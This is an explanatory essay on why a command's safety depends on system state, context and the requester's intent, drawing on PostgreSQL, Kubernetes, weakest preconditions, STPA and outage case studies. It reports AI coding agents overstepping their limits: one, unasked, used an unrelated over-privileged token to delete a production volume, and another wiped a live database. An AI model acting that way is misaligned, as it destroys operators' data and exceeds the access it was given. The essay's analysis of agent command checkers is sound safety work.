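# Why the safety of a software command depends on context and intent

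## Commands, effects, context and intent

A software command is an instruction to a computer system, such as to delete records, cut off a user's access, or take a machine out of service. Operators of large systems issue these commands all day, nearly always for routine maintenance. An identical command can also take a company offline or destroy its records. Command safety is the problem of telling these cases apart before the command runs.

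This problem used to arise only with administrators and the scripts they wrote, but it now also arises with agents. An agent is a program built on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that issues commands on its own to complete a task someone has set. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) divides an agent into a planner, which proposes the next command, and an executor, which runs it. A check fits between the two, and most of the difficulty lies in the information that check would need.

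| Command | Routine setting | Disastrous setting | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| `DROP TABLE orders` (delete the table named "orders") | A test copy of the database | The live database | Which data the name leads to, and whether anyone needs it |
| Revoke an access key | The key has leaked and a stranger may hold it | Every service logs in with the key | Who depends on the key at that moment |
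| Drain a server (move its work elsewhere) | One server, while others stand ready | Every server, one after another | How much capacity remains |

A database is an organized store of records, and a table is one named set of those records, such as a company's orders. The command `DROP TABLE orders` deletes the orders table. The *DROP TABLE* page in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database system, lists what is deleted with a table, including its indexes, triggers and constraints. Companies usually run at least two copies of a database: production, which real users depend on, and staging, which is for testing. Developers drop tables freely in staging because a script can rebuild them in seconds, but the same command in production removes every order customers have placed. The damage also depends on whether the company has a backup, a separate copy saved earlier, which the text of the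 command doesn't show. With a backup from last night, the company loses only the orders placed since then, but without one it loses them all.

The second row concerns credentials, the secrets (passwords, keys) that people and programs use to prove to a system that they may have access. *How do I securely manage IAM access keys?*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, tells customers who suspect a leak to deactivate the key immediately. Elsewhere, AWS tells them to check that nobody still uses a key before deleting it, since anything that relies on the key loses access and the deletion can't be undone. Both pieces of advice are sound, but they conflict when every service uses a key that has leaked. For this case, Google Cloud recommends creating a new key, delivering it to everything that needs one, and then revoking the old one. That avoids the outage, but whoever has the leaked key can keep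 using it until it is revoked.

Draining a server means moving its work to other machines so that someone can repair it or switch it off. The documentation for Kubernetes, a system that spreads programs over a group of machines, treats this as the normal first step before an upgrade (*Safely Drain a Node*). It works because users' requests can be rerouted to other machines without the users noticing. Google's *Managing Load* describes a balancer that constantly shifts live traffic between groups of machines to match demand to capacity. If an operator drains one server of twenty, the other nineteen absorb its share. Draining all twenty would stop the service, but trouble would probably start well before the twentieth, because one overloaded copy of a service can fail, push its load onto the rest and bring them down in turn, as Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* explains. The twelfth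 drain command might set off such a failure, even though it differs from the first only in the name of the machine.

### The effect as a function

The command, then, is only the text of an instruction together with its arguments, the particulars that follow the verb, such as the name of the table. The state is everything stored or running in the system when the command executes, including what its names and credentials point to. The effect is the change that the command makes when it runs in a particular state. Let $S$ be the set of all states the system could be in. A command $c$ corresponds to a function

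$$f_c : S \to S, \qquad s' = f_c(s)$$

where $s$ is the state before and $s'$ the state after. The effect is the difference between the two.

In PostgreSQL, `DROP TABLE orders` can destroy data or do nothing, depending on the state $s$ in which it runs. If the table exists, nothing else depends on it and the user has permission to drop it, then $s'$ is $s$ without the table and its attachments. In three other documented cases the command fails and $s'$ equals $s$. The first is that no table has that name. The second is that something else depends on `orders`, such as a view (a saved query that people read as if it were a table), because PostgreSQL by default refuses to drop a table with dependents. The third is that the user is neither the owner of the table, nor the owner of its schema (the named group of tables it sits in), nor a superuser.

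An expert can learn $f_c$ from that line, but not $s$. The same command can even have a different effect from one run to the next. Google's *Emergency Response* describes an accident in which a request to retire a single installation, when repeated, sent the machines of every such installation in the world to have their disks wiped.

The word "revoke" can refer to several different operations. AWS's *How an IAM administrator can manage IAM user access keys* distinguishes deactivating a key, which an administrator can reverse, from deleting it, which is permanent. Neither operation necessarily has the effect the user intends. On Google Cloud, some short-lived tokens (temporary passes that a program obtains with its key) stay valid after the key is deleted, by default for up to an hour. Someone who deletes a leaked key may therefore believe the intruder has lost access while the intruder is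 still reading files.

The formula leaves out the fact that the same command in the same state may lead to more than one outcome. This happens in real systems because other people and programs act on them at the same time. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's surroundings with nearly the same function, except that its version also returns an observation (the output the agent sees) and is non-deterministic, meaning it allows for several outcomes. A careful checker therefore has to consider every state that might follow, including the unlikely bad ones.

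### Acceptability as a relation

Even with complete information about $s$ and $s'$, a checker could establish that a command would delete 4,000 emails from a mailbox, but not whether to allow it. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that whether deleting email is appropriate may depend on what the emails contain, on the goal (clearing out trash or erasing something sensitive), and on whether the account is for work or private life. The change to the mailbox could be the same in every case.

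Intent and authorization are missing. Intent is what the requester wants achieved, and it may be wider or narrower than the words of the request. The intent behind "Delete the test tables" is narrower than the words if one of the tables, `test_results`, holds patients' blood counts. Authorization is permission for this action on this target from someone entitled to give it. PostgreSQL's ownership check only roughly approximates authorization, since a superuser's login can drop any table whether or not anyone entitled to decide has agreed. Context is the state, the history of the task, the person asking, the purpose and the rules in force, taken together.

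Acceptability is then a relation between three things,

$$\mathrm{Acceptable}(c, s, r)$$

where $r$ stands for the request: who is asking, for what purpose, with what authorization and under what rules. Compare a label, which is a function $L(c)$ that takes the text alone and returns "safe" or "dangerous". Take any row of the table, and hold the text fixed. The relation is true in the routine setting and false in the disastrous one, while $L$ has to return the same word for both. It is wrong once whichever word it picks. This argument does not depend on how $L$ arrives at its answer, so replacing a crude $L$ with a brilliant one gains nothing on these cases.

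People build checkers of this form, sometimes as a point of comparison. *CARE* (2026), which studies how to check agents' commands before they run, includes one among its baselines. A language model with thirty billion parameters receives the proposed command and an instruction to follow standard safety guidelines, and must answer with one word, SAFE or DANGEROUS. The word DANGEROUS blocks the command, and any other output lets it through. The prompt includes the command but not the state, the task or the person who set it. The model's randomness is also set to zero, which makes the baseline close to a textbook $L(c)$.

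Labeling a command "safe" or "unsafe" works when the label would be the same in every setting where the checker will be used. On a disposable test machine that holds nothing of value, nearly every command deserves "safe", and a command that only lists the files in a folder deserves it almost anywhere. Labels can work well for a narrow tool because its context varies little. They suit agents poorly because the same agent may tidy a test database and repair the live one on the same day.

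Siu and colleagues come to the relational view from computer security, and call security "a relational property between an action and a context". Their context has six parts: the user's prompt, the history of actions and observations, the agent's stored memory, the state of its environment, the list of sources the system has authenticated, and a map of who may access what. Their example is an instruction to delete the file with ID 13, identical in two scenarios and legitimate in only one, because the person behind it and the objective differ. They count an action as secure if it passes four tests:

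- the task is a permitted one and the agent has kept to it;
- this particular action serves the task;
- the instructions behind the action come from authenticated sources, or the action serves the task anyway;
- information flows only where permissions allow.

Their list of six includes the state of the environment, but none of the four tests takes it as an input. The state affects a verdict only through what the agent has observed. Two states that the agent's history does not distinguish therefore get the same verdict, even if one of them is production. This is reasonable for defining attacks on agents, but it leaves out the accident in the first row of the table, where an authorized agent on a permitted task uses a name that happens to lead to the live database. The relation above keeps $s$ as a separate argument to cover such cases.

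Engineers who work on physical hazards also consider how conditions combine. *Accident analysis and systems thinking* (2016) quotes Nancy Leveson, a system safety researcher, on what a safety rule looks like and uses her example: the power must never be on when the access door is open. Either condition is safe alone, but the two together are dangerous, so inspecting only the switch would not reveal the hazard.

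### The text and its consequences

A syntactic property describes how text is written. For example, a program can check in microseconds whether a command contains the word DROP, without knowing anything about the system. A semantic property describes what a program does when it runs, such as removing rows from `orders`. People care about whether data that someone needs is lost. The command and the state of the system determine whether the data is lost, but whether someone needs it depends on people and may not be recorded anywhere on the machine.

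Text filters use the first kind of property as a proxy for what people care about. Take a filter that blocks every command containing "DROP", and give it this line:

`DROP TABLE IF EXISTS import_tmp`

In a database with no table of that name, PostgreSQL prints a notice and changes nothing. Setup scripts often open with such a line to make sure they start clean. The filter blocks it, which is a false positive: a harmless command that a checker stops. Now give it this one:

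`DELETE FROM orders`

A `DELETE` statement with no condition removes every row but keeps the empty table. A filter that blocks only `DROP TABLE` lets it through, which is a false negative. A user could run this statement without trying to evade the filter, since the PostgreSQL page on `DROP TABLE` recommends `DELETE` or `TRUNCATE` for emptying a table without destroying it.

Adding those two words to the list would also stop the nightly job that deletes expired login sessions, and the filter would still pass `./cleanup.sh`, which runs a file of commands and contains no forbidden word. Siu and colleagues describe the same problem with the pattern "delete file", which stops legitimate cleanup if blocked and lets an attacker destroy data if allowed. Tsai and Bagdasarian attribute the problem to fixed rules, whose writers cannot foresee every context and so make them too strict in some and too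 lax in others. The harmless line above would have done damage if `import_tmp` had existed and held a colleague's unsaved work. Blocking it would then have been right, but only by chance, because the filter checks only for forbidden words.

### Facts, rules and computation

People often complain that a machine can't tell whether a command is safe. This complaint can mean three different things. The drain command shows the differences well because Kubernetes lets operators define a specification for it, a written statement of what must and must not happen that is exact enough to check against. This specification, called a disruption budget, states how many copies of a program must stay available. If a program has three copies and a minimum of two, only one may be down at a time, and Kubernetes blocks any drain that would leave fewer than two healthy copies.

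The budget is useful only because Kubernetes can count the healthy copies at the moment of the drain. A checker given only the text of the command, like the baseline in *CARE*, cannot apply the budget, however well the budget is written. The checker should therefore be able to query the system, read the task and find out who is asking. Some facts will still be unavailable, such as an analyst's plan to use a table next week.

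A safety check can't enforce a rule that nobody has written down. Disruption budgets are optional in Kubernetes, so an operator may need two running copies without having written a budget that tells Kubernetes to keep them. More data doesn't solve this problem. A checker could read every row of a table called `invoices_2019` and still not learn that the company must keep it for an audit, if only an accountant knows about that duty. Somebody has to state the rule, and it is far from clear that anyone could state all such rules.

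Checking a budget takes only subtraction, but some rules cannot always be checked. Suppose an agent proposes to run a long script, and the rule is that the script must never delete `orders`. It follows from Rice's theorem that no procedure can correctly determine whether every possible program obeys such a rule and always finish, even when the rule is exact and all the code is available. A checker can work around this limit by refusing any script it cannot decide on.

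The three come in this order because each presupposes the one before. There is little point in asking whether a rule is computable if nobody has written it or the checker lacks the facts it refers to. They can also fail separately. `DROP TABLE orders`, for example, raises no deep problem of computation. PostgreSQL runs it, it finishes, and the manual makes clear what it does in a known state. When a checker misjudges that command, the cause is a missing fact or an unwritten rule, and blaming undecidability would misdirect the repair.

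## How the state of the system decides what a command does

The command `DROP TABLE orders` doesn't specify where the table is. One PostgreSQL database can hold several tables named `orders`, each in its own schema. Given only the table's name, PostgreSQL searches an ordered list of schemas, called the search path, and uses the first match. The search path is a session setting, so it doesn't appear in the command. If a developer's session lists the schema `scratch` before `shop`, the command deletes a scratch copy. If she logs in from another machine, where the list has only `shop`, the same command deletes the shop's orders. Writing `DROP TABLE shop.orders` specifies the schema, but the database still depends on her connection.

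### What the words lead to

The effect of a file command also depends on where it is run. `rm -r data` deletes the folder `data` inside the user's current folder (the working directory). In a test folder, that might remove a few sample files, but in the shop's main folder it might remove every document customers have uploaded.

Environment variables are named values that a session keeps in memory and that the shell, the program that reads typed commands, fills in just before it runs a line. Take a common line from build scripts:

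`rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`

The command `rm -rf $BUILD_DIR/*` clears out leftover build files if `BUILD_DIR` holds `/tmp/build`. If the variable is unset, the shell replaces it with nothing, and the line becomes `rm -rf /*`, which deletes every file on the machine that the user has permission to delete. A checker that reads the line after the shell has substituted the variable will catch this case.

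The effect of a command also depends on the connection. An administrator with two windows open, one connected to staging and one to production, can type the same `DROP TABLE` into either. When the user doesn't name a server and database, PostgreSQL's command-line client takes them from environment variables, so the same command can reach a different database from one day to the next. The login matters too, because `DROP TABLE orders` produces an error with a read-only login but deletes the table with a superuser's. The credentials can come from a password file, in which case they don't appear in the command.

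### Which copies survive

The harm a deletion does depends on which copies of the data remain. A replica is a second database that continuously applies every change made to the first, so that it can take over if the first machine fails. It applies deletions too, usually within seconds, so it protects well against a broken disk but hardly at all against a wrong command. In 2024, a cloud provider mistakenly deleted the systems of an Australian fund with $124 billion. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that replication across regions did not stop the deletion, and that the fund kept its data only because it had a backup with a third party.

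A backup preserves data that is later deleted from the database, but its location matters. Suppose last night's backup is on the same disk as the database. It would survive `DROP TABLE orders`, which removes only one table, but not a command that deletes the disk. So it isn't enough to know that a backup exists; you also need to know which commands it would survive.

### The weakest precondition

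Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, worked out a way to state exactly which states a command is safe in. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, starts from the result that somebody wants, a condition $R$ on the state after the command, and works backwards to the states from which the command is sure to deliver it. The weakest precondition of a command $c$ for the result $R$ is

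$$wp(c, R) = \{\, s \in S : c \text{ always finishes from } s \text{, and every state it can end in satisfies } R \,\}$$

When a command always finishes and has only one possible outcome, $s$ belongs to $wp(c,R)$ exactly when $f_c(s)$ satisfies $R$. The longer form covers commands with several possible outcomes and requires all of them to satisfy $R$.

This calculation for `DROP TABLE orders` uses invented numbers. A shop takes 200 orders an hour, day and night. At 15:00 the table holds 48,000 rows, and two views depend on it. The last backup finished at 02:00 on a separate server, so it is 13 hours old. The owner can tolerate losing one hour of orders, so $R$ is "at most one hour of orders is gone for good".

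Let $e$ mean that the table exists, $p$ that the user has permission to drop it, $d$ the number of dependent views, $n$ the number of rows and $b$ the age of the backup in hours. If $e$ and $p$ are true and $d$ is zero, PostgreSQL deletes the table. The loss is then $b$ hours of orders, or nothing if the table was empty. In every other case PostgreSQL refuses and nobody loses anything. So

$$wp(\texttt{DROP TABLE orders}, R) \;=\; \neg e \,\lor\, \neg p \,\lor\, d > 0 \,\lor\, n = 0 \,\lor\, b \le 1$$

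where $\neg$ means "not" and $\lor$ means "or". Any one of the five conditions is enough. The same command in four states gives:

| State (invented) | Rows | Views | Age of backup | What happens | Orders lost | Inside the precondition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15:00 | 48,000 | 2 | 13 hours | PostgreSQL refuses | 0 | Yes |
| 15:00, both views just removed | 48,000 | 0 | 13 hours | Table deleted | 2,600 | No |
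| 02:30 the next night, no views | 50,300 | 0 | half an hour | Table deleted | 100 | Yes |
| Empty table, never backed up | 0 | 0 | none | Table deleted | 0 | Yes |

The first state passes only because PostgreSQL rejects the command. Adding `CASCADE` makes PostgreSQL delete the dependents as well, so the term $d > 0$ drops out of the formula. The same state then loses 2,600 orders and both views.

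"Weakest" means that the condition admits as many states as it can while still guaranteeing $R$. A stricter rule such as "drop only empty tables" also guarantees $R$, but it produces a false positive by forbidding the drop at 02:30, which $R$ allows. A rule looser than the weakest precondition produces a false negative, because it admits some state in which the command breaks $R$. A checker that knew the whole state and could compute the weakest precondition would make neither mistake, measured against $R$.

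It would still have any flaws that $R$ has. At 02:30 the shop loses only 100 orders, but it can't take new ones until somebody restores the table, and this $R$ doesn't account for interruptions. The variable $b$ also has to be the age of the newest backup that exists after the command has run, since the test applies to $f_c(s)$. `DROP TABLE` almost never changes which backup is newest, but a command that deletes a whole disk can delete the recent backups stored on it and raise $b$ from 13 hours to three months.

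### Between the check and the command

The weakest precondition must hold when the command starts, but a checker has to read the state slightly earlier. Lampson (2023) uses Hoare logic, a standard way of reasoning about programs, to explain the problem this causes. The notation $\{P\}\,c\,\{Q\}$ means that if the state satisfies $P$ and $c$ runs, the resulting state satisfies $Q$. If one command leaves the state satisfying $R$, and a second command produces $Q$ from any state satisfying $R$, then running them in order produces $Q$. This reasoning assumes that nothing changes the state between the two commands, which is true when only one program is acting. If other programs or people are also acting, they can make $R$ false before the second command starts.

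A command that was safe when it was checked can do harm by the time it runs. Suppose that at 15:00:00 a check finds that two views depend on `orders`, so a plain `DROP TABLE` can do no harm. At 15:00:20 a colleague who is clearing out old reports deletes both views. At 15:00:40 the `DROP TABLE` runs and deletes 2,600 orders, although the check was correct when it was made and the colleague did nothing wrong. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. The risk grows with the time between the check and the command, as when a person approves a command in the morning and it runs in the afternoon.

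Within one database, a user can close the gap between checking a table and deleting it. PostgreSQL lets the user lock the table so that nobody else can add rows, count what is there, and then either delete the table or back out, all as a single step to other users. PostgreSQL's default refusal to drop a table that other objects depend on also leaves no gap, because it checks for those objects at the moment of the drop. But the user's lock doesn't cover the backup server, so the user can only check the backup's age as late as possible. Delaying the deletion helps more, because someone can still cancel it if the check turns out to be out of date.

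### PocketOS

PocketOS, a small company that sells booking software to car rental firms, lost its production database on Friday, April 24, 2026 (date from the AI Incident Database's *Railway API*). The company kept its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company, and was using Cursor, a coding agent, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, which founder Jer Crane published the next day, the agent was doing a routine job in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a disk rented in the cloud.

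To do that it needed a credential, and it found one, a long-lived Railway token, in a file that had nothing to do with the job. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses for its services. The token could in fact do anything in the account. With it the agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway instructions. The part that mattered was this:

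`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

The volume held the production data, and deleting it took nine seconds. By Crane's account, Railway stored a volume's backups on the volume itself, so they were deleted too, and the newest copy he could still reach was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

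A reader of that one line can see that it deletes a volume, but whether this is a disaster depends on at least four facts outside it: which environment the string of digits pointed to (production), what the token could access, where the backups were, and how soon the deletion took effect. A deletion sent through the API took effect at once, whereas the same deletion in Railway's dashboard, the web page where customers manage their account, waited 48 hours and could be undone. Checking these facts requires no judgment about anyone's purpose, so in principle a machine could have looked up all four before the call.

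A human customer of Railway made the same mistake on April 13, eleven days earlier. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) reports that the customer found two volumes attached to one database at the same place and tried to remove the spare, but used the same `volumeDelete` call on the volume with the production data. A Railway employee answered that the API deletes immediately and permanently, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Railway's own account of the PocketOS case, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab), argues that a human knows "production" and "staging" mean different things even when the API treats them alike. That may be true, but knowing the difference doesn't much help a person tell two volume IDs apart.

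The published accounts disagree on several points, most of all on whether the lost data was recovered. Crane wrote that he had restored the three-month-old copy and that Railway, more than 30 hours on, still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the rest. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, treats the data from those three months as permanently lost, and Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover it. Both follow Crane's early version. Abdelwahab, writing later, states that Railway recovered the database and that the customer has all its data back. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* also report a recovery. The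 later accounts are more reliable here. Upsun, another hosting company, puts the recovery on Sunday evening, after about thirty hours. Friday afternoon to Sunday evening is closer to fifty hours, so the thirty-hour figure probably comes from Crane's Saturday post.

Crane and Railway also disagree about the backups. Crane, citing Railway's documentation, wrote that wiping a volume deletes them. Abdelwahab says that the API call made the backups look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate "disaster backups" offsite for every customer. If so, the last surviving backup was never three months old, but the customer had no way to know that. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* (2026), docrocket-mad, a later Railway customer who had accidentally deleted a whole schema, cited the PocketOS case and asked Railway to look for the same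 kind of copy. Crane also complained that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the steps for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reports that the agent misread a command to "clean up unused resources", but that detail doesn't appear in Crane's post, so this report doesn't rely on it.

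Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent replied that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, hadn't checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had broken its rules. Many outlets printed this as a confession, but it is weak evidence about what led to the call. The model wrote it after the deletion, when the conversation already described the disaster, and a language model can produce a fluent story about guessing whether or not it had guessed. The Verge advised readers to be skeptical of details that came from the chatbot. Railway confirmed the request and the token's powers, so those facts don't depend on the chatbot. A record of what the model generated before the call would be better evidence, but Crane's post doesn't include one.

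Railway fixed this by changing the command so that every deletion through the API now waits 48 hours, as in the dashboard. In terms of the formula, the company replaced $f_c$ with a less destructive function, and the weakest precondition for "the data is recoverable" grew to cover nearly every state in which someone notices within two days. The fix works even when the checker knows nothing about the volume, which is a large advantage over teaching every agent to look up the volume first.

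### The live database as a scratch copy

A similar accident in July 2026 involved a newer model, Claude Opus 5, but the evidence is thinner. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* ("The database is destroyed. It's my fault"), retells the developer's Reddit post and includes no confirmation from any of the companies involved. The technical details are still specific enough to follow.

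The developer was reworking part of a personal website and had connected the agent to its live database, hosted on Supabase. The agent was free to run commands and fix problems on its own. It used Prisma, a toolkit for managing databases, and ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares two versions of a database's structure. Prisma can do this with a shadow database, a disposable copy that it wipes and then rebuilds by replaying the project's migrations (saved scripts that create and alter tables). The agent gave the live database's address in `--shadow-database-url`, the parameter that tells Prisma which database to use as the shadow, and Prisma wiped the live database.

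The reset affected all 22 tables. It deleted almost 130 entries about software tools, along with users, reviews and likes. It also removed two tables, `BlogPost` and `ApiKey`, entirely, because the migrations folder was out of date and contained nothing to recreate them. So the command's effect depended on both the address and how well the migrations folder had been maintained. The developer restored most of the content from backups and other sources, and the site wasn't a critical service.

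This command's wording is milder than in any earlier example. It contains neither `DROP` nor `DELETE`, so a filter for those words would miss it, and people usually run a "diff" just to look at things. A simple check that stopped the command if the shadow address matched the live site's address would have worked. The check needs one fact from outside the command, which is the live address. Antipov reports familiar recommendations for such setups, including separate test databases, read-only access by default and confirmation before commands such as `prisma migrate`. Confirmation would have stopped this command, but it would also have interrupted all the harmless ones of the same family, and the developer would eventually have approved them out of habit.

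### The certificates that had to go within a day

The deletions above were not urgent, and leaving the data alone would have harmed nobody. Deciding whether to revoke a certificate is harder. A certificate is a file that a website uses to prove its identity to a browser and set up an encrypted connection. Companies called certificate authorities issue certificates, and when an authority revokes one, browsers and other programs that check for revocation stop trusting that certificate.

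DigiCert, a large certificate authority, must confirm that a customer controls a web domain before it issues a certificate for it. In one method, the customer places a random value from DigiCert in the domain's public records. One variant requires an underscore before the value so that it can't match a real domain name. DigiCert (2024) disclosed in July of that year that part of its software had left out the underscore and hadn't checked for it. The fault dated from a redesign begun in 2019 and affected about 0.4% of the relevant domain validations. The rules of the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers set common standards, required DigiCert to revoke the affected certificates within 24 hours. DigiCert said that "no extensions or delays" were allowed.

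On July 30, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency's alert *DigiCert Certificate Revocations* (2024) warned that revocation "may cause temporary disruptions" to websites, services and applications. DigiCert reported its failure to meet the revocation deadline on Mozilla's public bug tracker. According to that report, *DigiCert: Delayed revocation of 1910322* (Rowley, 2024), DigiCert told customers on the evening of July 29 (all times UTC) that they had 24 hours. The next day one customer went to court, and at 19:01 a judge temporarily barred DigiCert from revoking that customer's certificates. Less than an hour later, DigiCert decided to give all customers up to 120 hours.

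DigiCert's status notice of July 30 explained that some operators of critical infrastructure couldn't replace all their certificates in time without "critical service interruptions". Customers with exceptional circumstances could ask for a delay until August 3, and DigiCert would revoke the rest on July 31 at 19:30 UTC, the same deadline CISA gave in its updated alert. DigiCert received so many requests for exceptions that its staff couldn't tell which were valid, so it postponed almost all the revocations to August 3 and finished them that day. Rowley's report puts the total at 83,267 web certificates. Cloudways, a hosting company, put the number of affected customers at 6,807. DigiCert also found 1,308 email certificates with the same fault and revoked those by August 9, which is why a later version of its statement gives that date as the deadline.

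The command was the same for each of the 83,267 certificates, but its effect depended on whether the customer had already installed a replacement. Revoking a certificate that had been replaced did no harm, while revoking one that hadn't could take down the service it protected, such as a payment system or a hospital portal. DigiCert had no list of which certificates had been replaced, because it hadn't planned to grant delays and so hadn't collected the information. Some customers had also mistaken the warning email for a phishing attempt.

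The danger the rule guards against was tiny in this case. The random value had at least 150 bits of randomness, and DigiCert called the odds of a collision with a real domain name practically negligible. Delay therefore looks like the better choice for that week, but people in the thread Rowley opened still had a decent case against it. One argued that the affair would not have happened if DigiCert had revoked first and told customers afterwards. Another asked what analysis DigiCert had done of the risk to the public from leaving more than 83,000 certificates in place. Chrome's representative repeated an earlier worry that late revocation was becoming routine, and added that Chrome had no authority to grant exceptions and had left DigiCert to weigh the risks. Each exception also gives customers less reason to automate their replacements, and DigiCert named the lack of automation as the main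 cause of the delay.

### A healthy rule at every site at once

Facebook disappeared from the internet for about five and a half hours on October 4, 2021. A private network called the backbone connects its data centers, and engineers regularly take parts of it offline to mend a fiber or add capacity. According to Facebook (2021), during one such job somebody issued a command meant to assess the backbone's available capacity, and it took down every connection in the backbone. Facebook had an audit tool to stop commands like that one, but a bug in the tool let it through.

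Facebook's account leaves out the text of the command, and a spokesman told Communications of the ACM that the company had nothing to add. So readers cannot tell whether the command itself was wrong or had worked without trouble on other days. The second half of the outage is better documented.

Facebook's smaller sites around the world ran DNS servers, which translate names like facebook.com into the numerical addresses of machines. Each site used the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to advertise routes, which tell other networks how to reach the site. If a site couldn't reach the data centers, it withdrew its routes. This is the right response when one site has a broken cable, because users' requests go to another site that still works. On October 4, no site could reach a data center, so they all withdrew their routes, and the DNS servers became unreachable even though they were all still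 running.

Martinho and Strickx watched the outage from outside Facebook, at the network company Cloudflare, and described it in *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*. They saw a burst of routing changes from Facebook at about 15:40 UTC. The name facebook.com stopped working at about 15:50 and came back at 21:20. In between, apps and people kept retrying, and DNS servers elsewhere received thirty times the usual number of queries.

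The rule used only one local fact, that the site couldn't reach the data centers. This could mean that the site was broken and the others were fine, or that the whole backbone was down, and the rule had to respond the same way to both. A better rule would use the number of sites still advertising, but a cut-off site may have trouble getting that number when it needs it. A simpler fix would be to have a few sites that never withdraw their advertisements. Facebook's apps would still have failed because the data centers were unreachable, but its domain names would have kept resolving.

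Losing DNS slowed the repair. Engineers couldn't reach the data centers over the network, and many of their internal tools had failed because they depended on DNS. Facebook sent staff to the buildings, where physical security designed to keep intruders out delayed the staff too. Even after the backbone was restored, engineers couldn't switch everything on at once. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden surge might have caused new crashes. Facebook credits its regular drills, in which it takes a data center or a whole region offline, for a restart without further failures.

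### Unsafe control actions

Nancy Leveson and John Thomas developed a method of hazard analysis called STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) that applies to cases like these. Its central term is the unsafe control action, which the *STPA Handbook* defines as a command that leads to a hazard in a specific context and a worst-case environment. The handbook gives the example of an aircraft's automatic brake. Braking is necessary after landing but can run the plane off the end of the runway during takeoff, so nobody can assess the brake command without knowing when it is given. The handbook adds that engineers would never build in an action that was unsafe in every context.

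An action can be unsafe in four ways, and Thomas (2019), in *STPA Introduction*, uses the same four columns in his teaching slides. Applied to the certificates and the routes, they look like this:

| How the action is unsafe | Revoking a certificate | Withdrawing a site's routes |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A certificate that rests on a faulty check stays valid, perhaps in the hands of an impostor | A site that has lost the data centers goes on attracting users it can't serve |
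| Given | A critical service has no replacement certificate and goes down | Every site withdraws, and nobody can find any of them |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Revocation comes before the customer has installed the new certificate | A site withdraws over a fault that would have cleared in a second |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Not applicable, since revocation is a single act | A site stays withdrawn after its connection has recovered |

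Analysts using the handbook write each entry as a sentence with five parts: who gives the command, which of the four ways applies, the command, the context and the resulting hazard. The entry for October 2021 would be "a DNS site withdraws its routes while all other sites are doing the same, so that no name can be looked up". Facebook's rule had no access to the context, which was that all the other sites were also withdrawing their routes.

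STPA keeps an unsafe control action on its list even when a safeguard exists, because it assumes the worst case, including that the safeguard fails. The failure of Facebook's audit tool is a good argument for that assumption. Johnny Young, a retired IBM security expert, complained to Communications of the ACM that, if Facebook's explanation was accurate, an intruder could have taken down the global network with one command.

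The second row of the table is a command given in a state outside its weakest precondition, and most discussion of dangerous commands stops there. The first row needs a different calculation. Dijkstra's small programming language includes a statement, `skip`, that does nothing, and its weakest precondition is

$$wp(\texttt{skip}, R) = R$$

Doing nothing gives an acceptable result only if the current state is already acceptable. It was acceptable at PocketOS, where the agent had a credential problem in staging but production was running normally. Leaving everything alone would have delayed the work by an afternoon at most. But DigiCert's certificates already violated the rules when the company discovered the fault. Similarly, a DNS site that has been cut off is already failing its users before it withdraws.

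Waiting is also riskier than `skip` because other people keep acting in the meantime. An intruder with a leaked key can continue reading files while a checker finds out who else uses it. A check that blocks every command it is unsure about would have saved PocketOS's database, but it would also leave the stolen key working.

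## How intent and authority decide whether the same effect is acceptable

Suppose a shop's database has a row for a customer called Vera Holt, and someone runs this line:

`DELETE FROM customers WHERE id = 4471`

The command deletes Holt's row from the database. If she asked the shop to erase her details and the privacy officer agreed, nobody has done anything wrong. If a support worker ran the command after losing an argument with her on the phone, that is misconduct. If a court has ordered the shop to keep her records, even the privacy officer may not run it. In each case the database goes from the same state $s$ to the same state $s'$, and only the request $r$ differs.

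Weakest preconditions can't distinguish these cases, because the $R$ in $wp(c, R)$ is a condition on the state after $c$ runs. Any $R$ that permits the privacy officer's deletion also permits the support worker's.

### Goal, words, endorsement and entitlement

People use "intent" loosely for several things, and a checker that has one of them may lack the others. The goal, which is intent in the strict sense, is the outcome the requester wants. The words are the request as typed. Endorsement is what the requester would accept if shown the exact command and its effect beforehand. Entitlement is what the requester has the power to permit, which depends on who owns the data and what rules apply, regardless of what the requester believes. Authorization requires that someone with that entitlement has actually given permission.

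Any two of these can come apart:

| Pair | Example |
|---|---|
| Goal and words | A developer wants to free disk space and asks an agent to delete the old log files. The logs are tiny, and a forgotten copy of the database is filling the disk. |
| Goal and endorsement | A manager wants the sales page to load faster. Deleting every order from before this year would do it, and she would refuse at once if anyone proposed it. |
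| Goal and entitlement | A clerk wants a friend's late fee to go away. Only the accounts manager may cancel fees. |
| Words and endorsement | An engineer tells an agent to stop all running jobs, having forgotten that payroll is one of them. |
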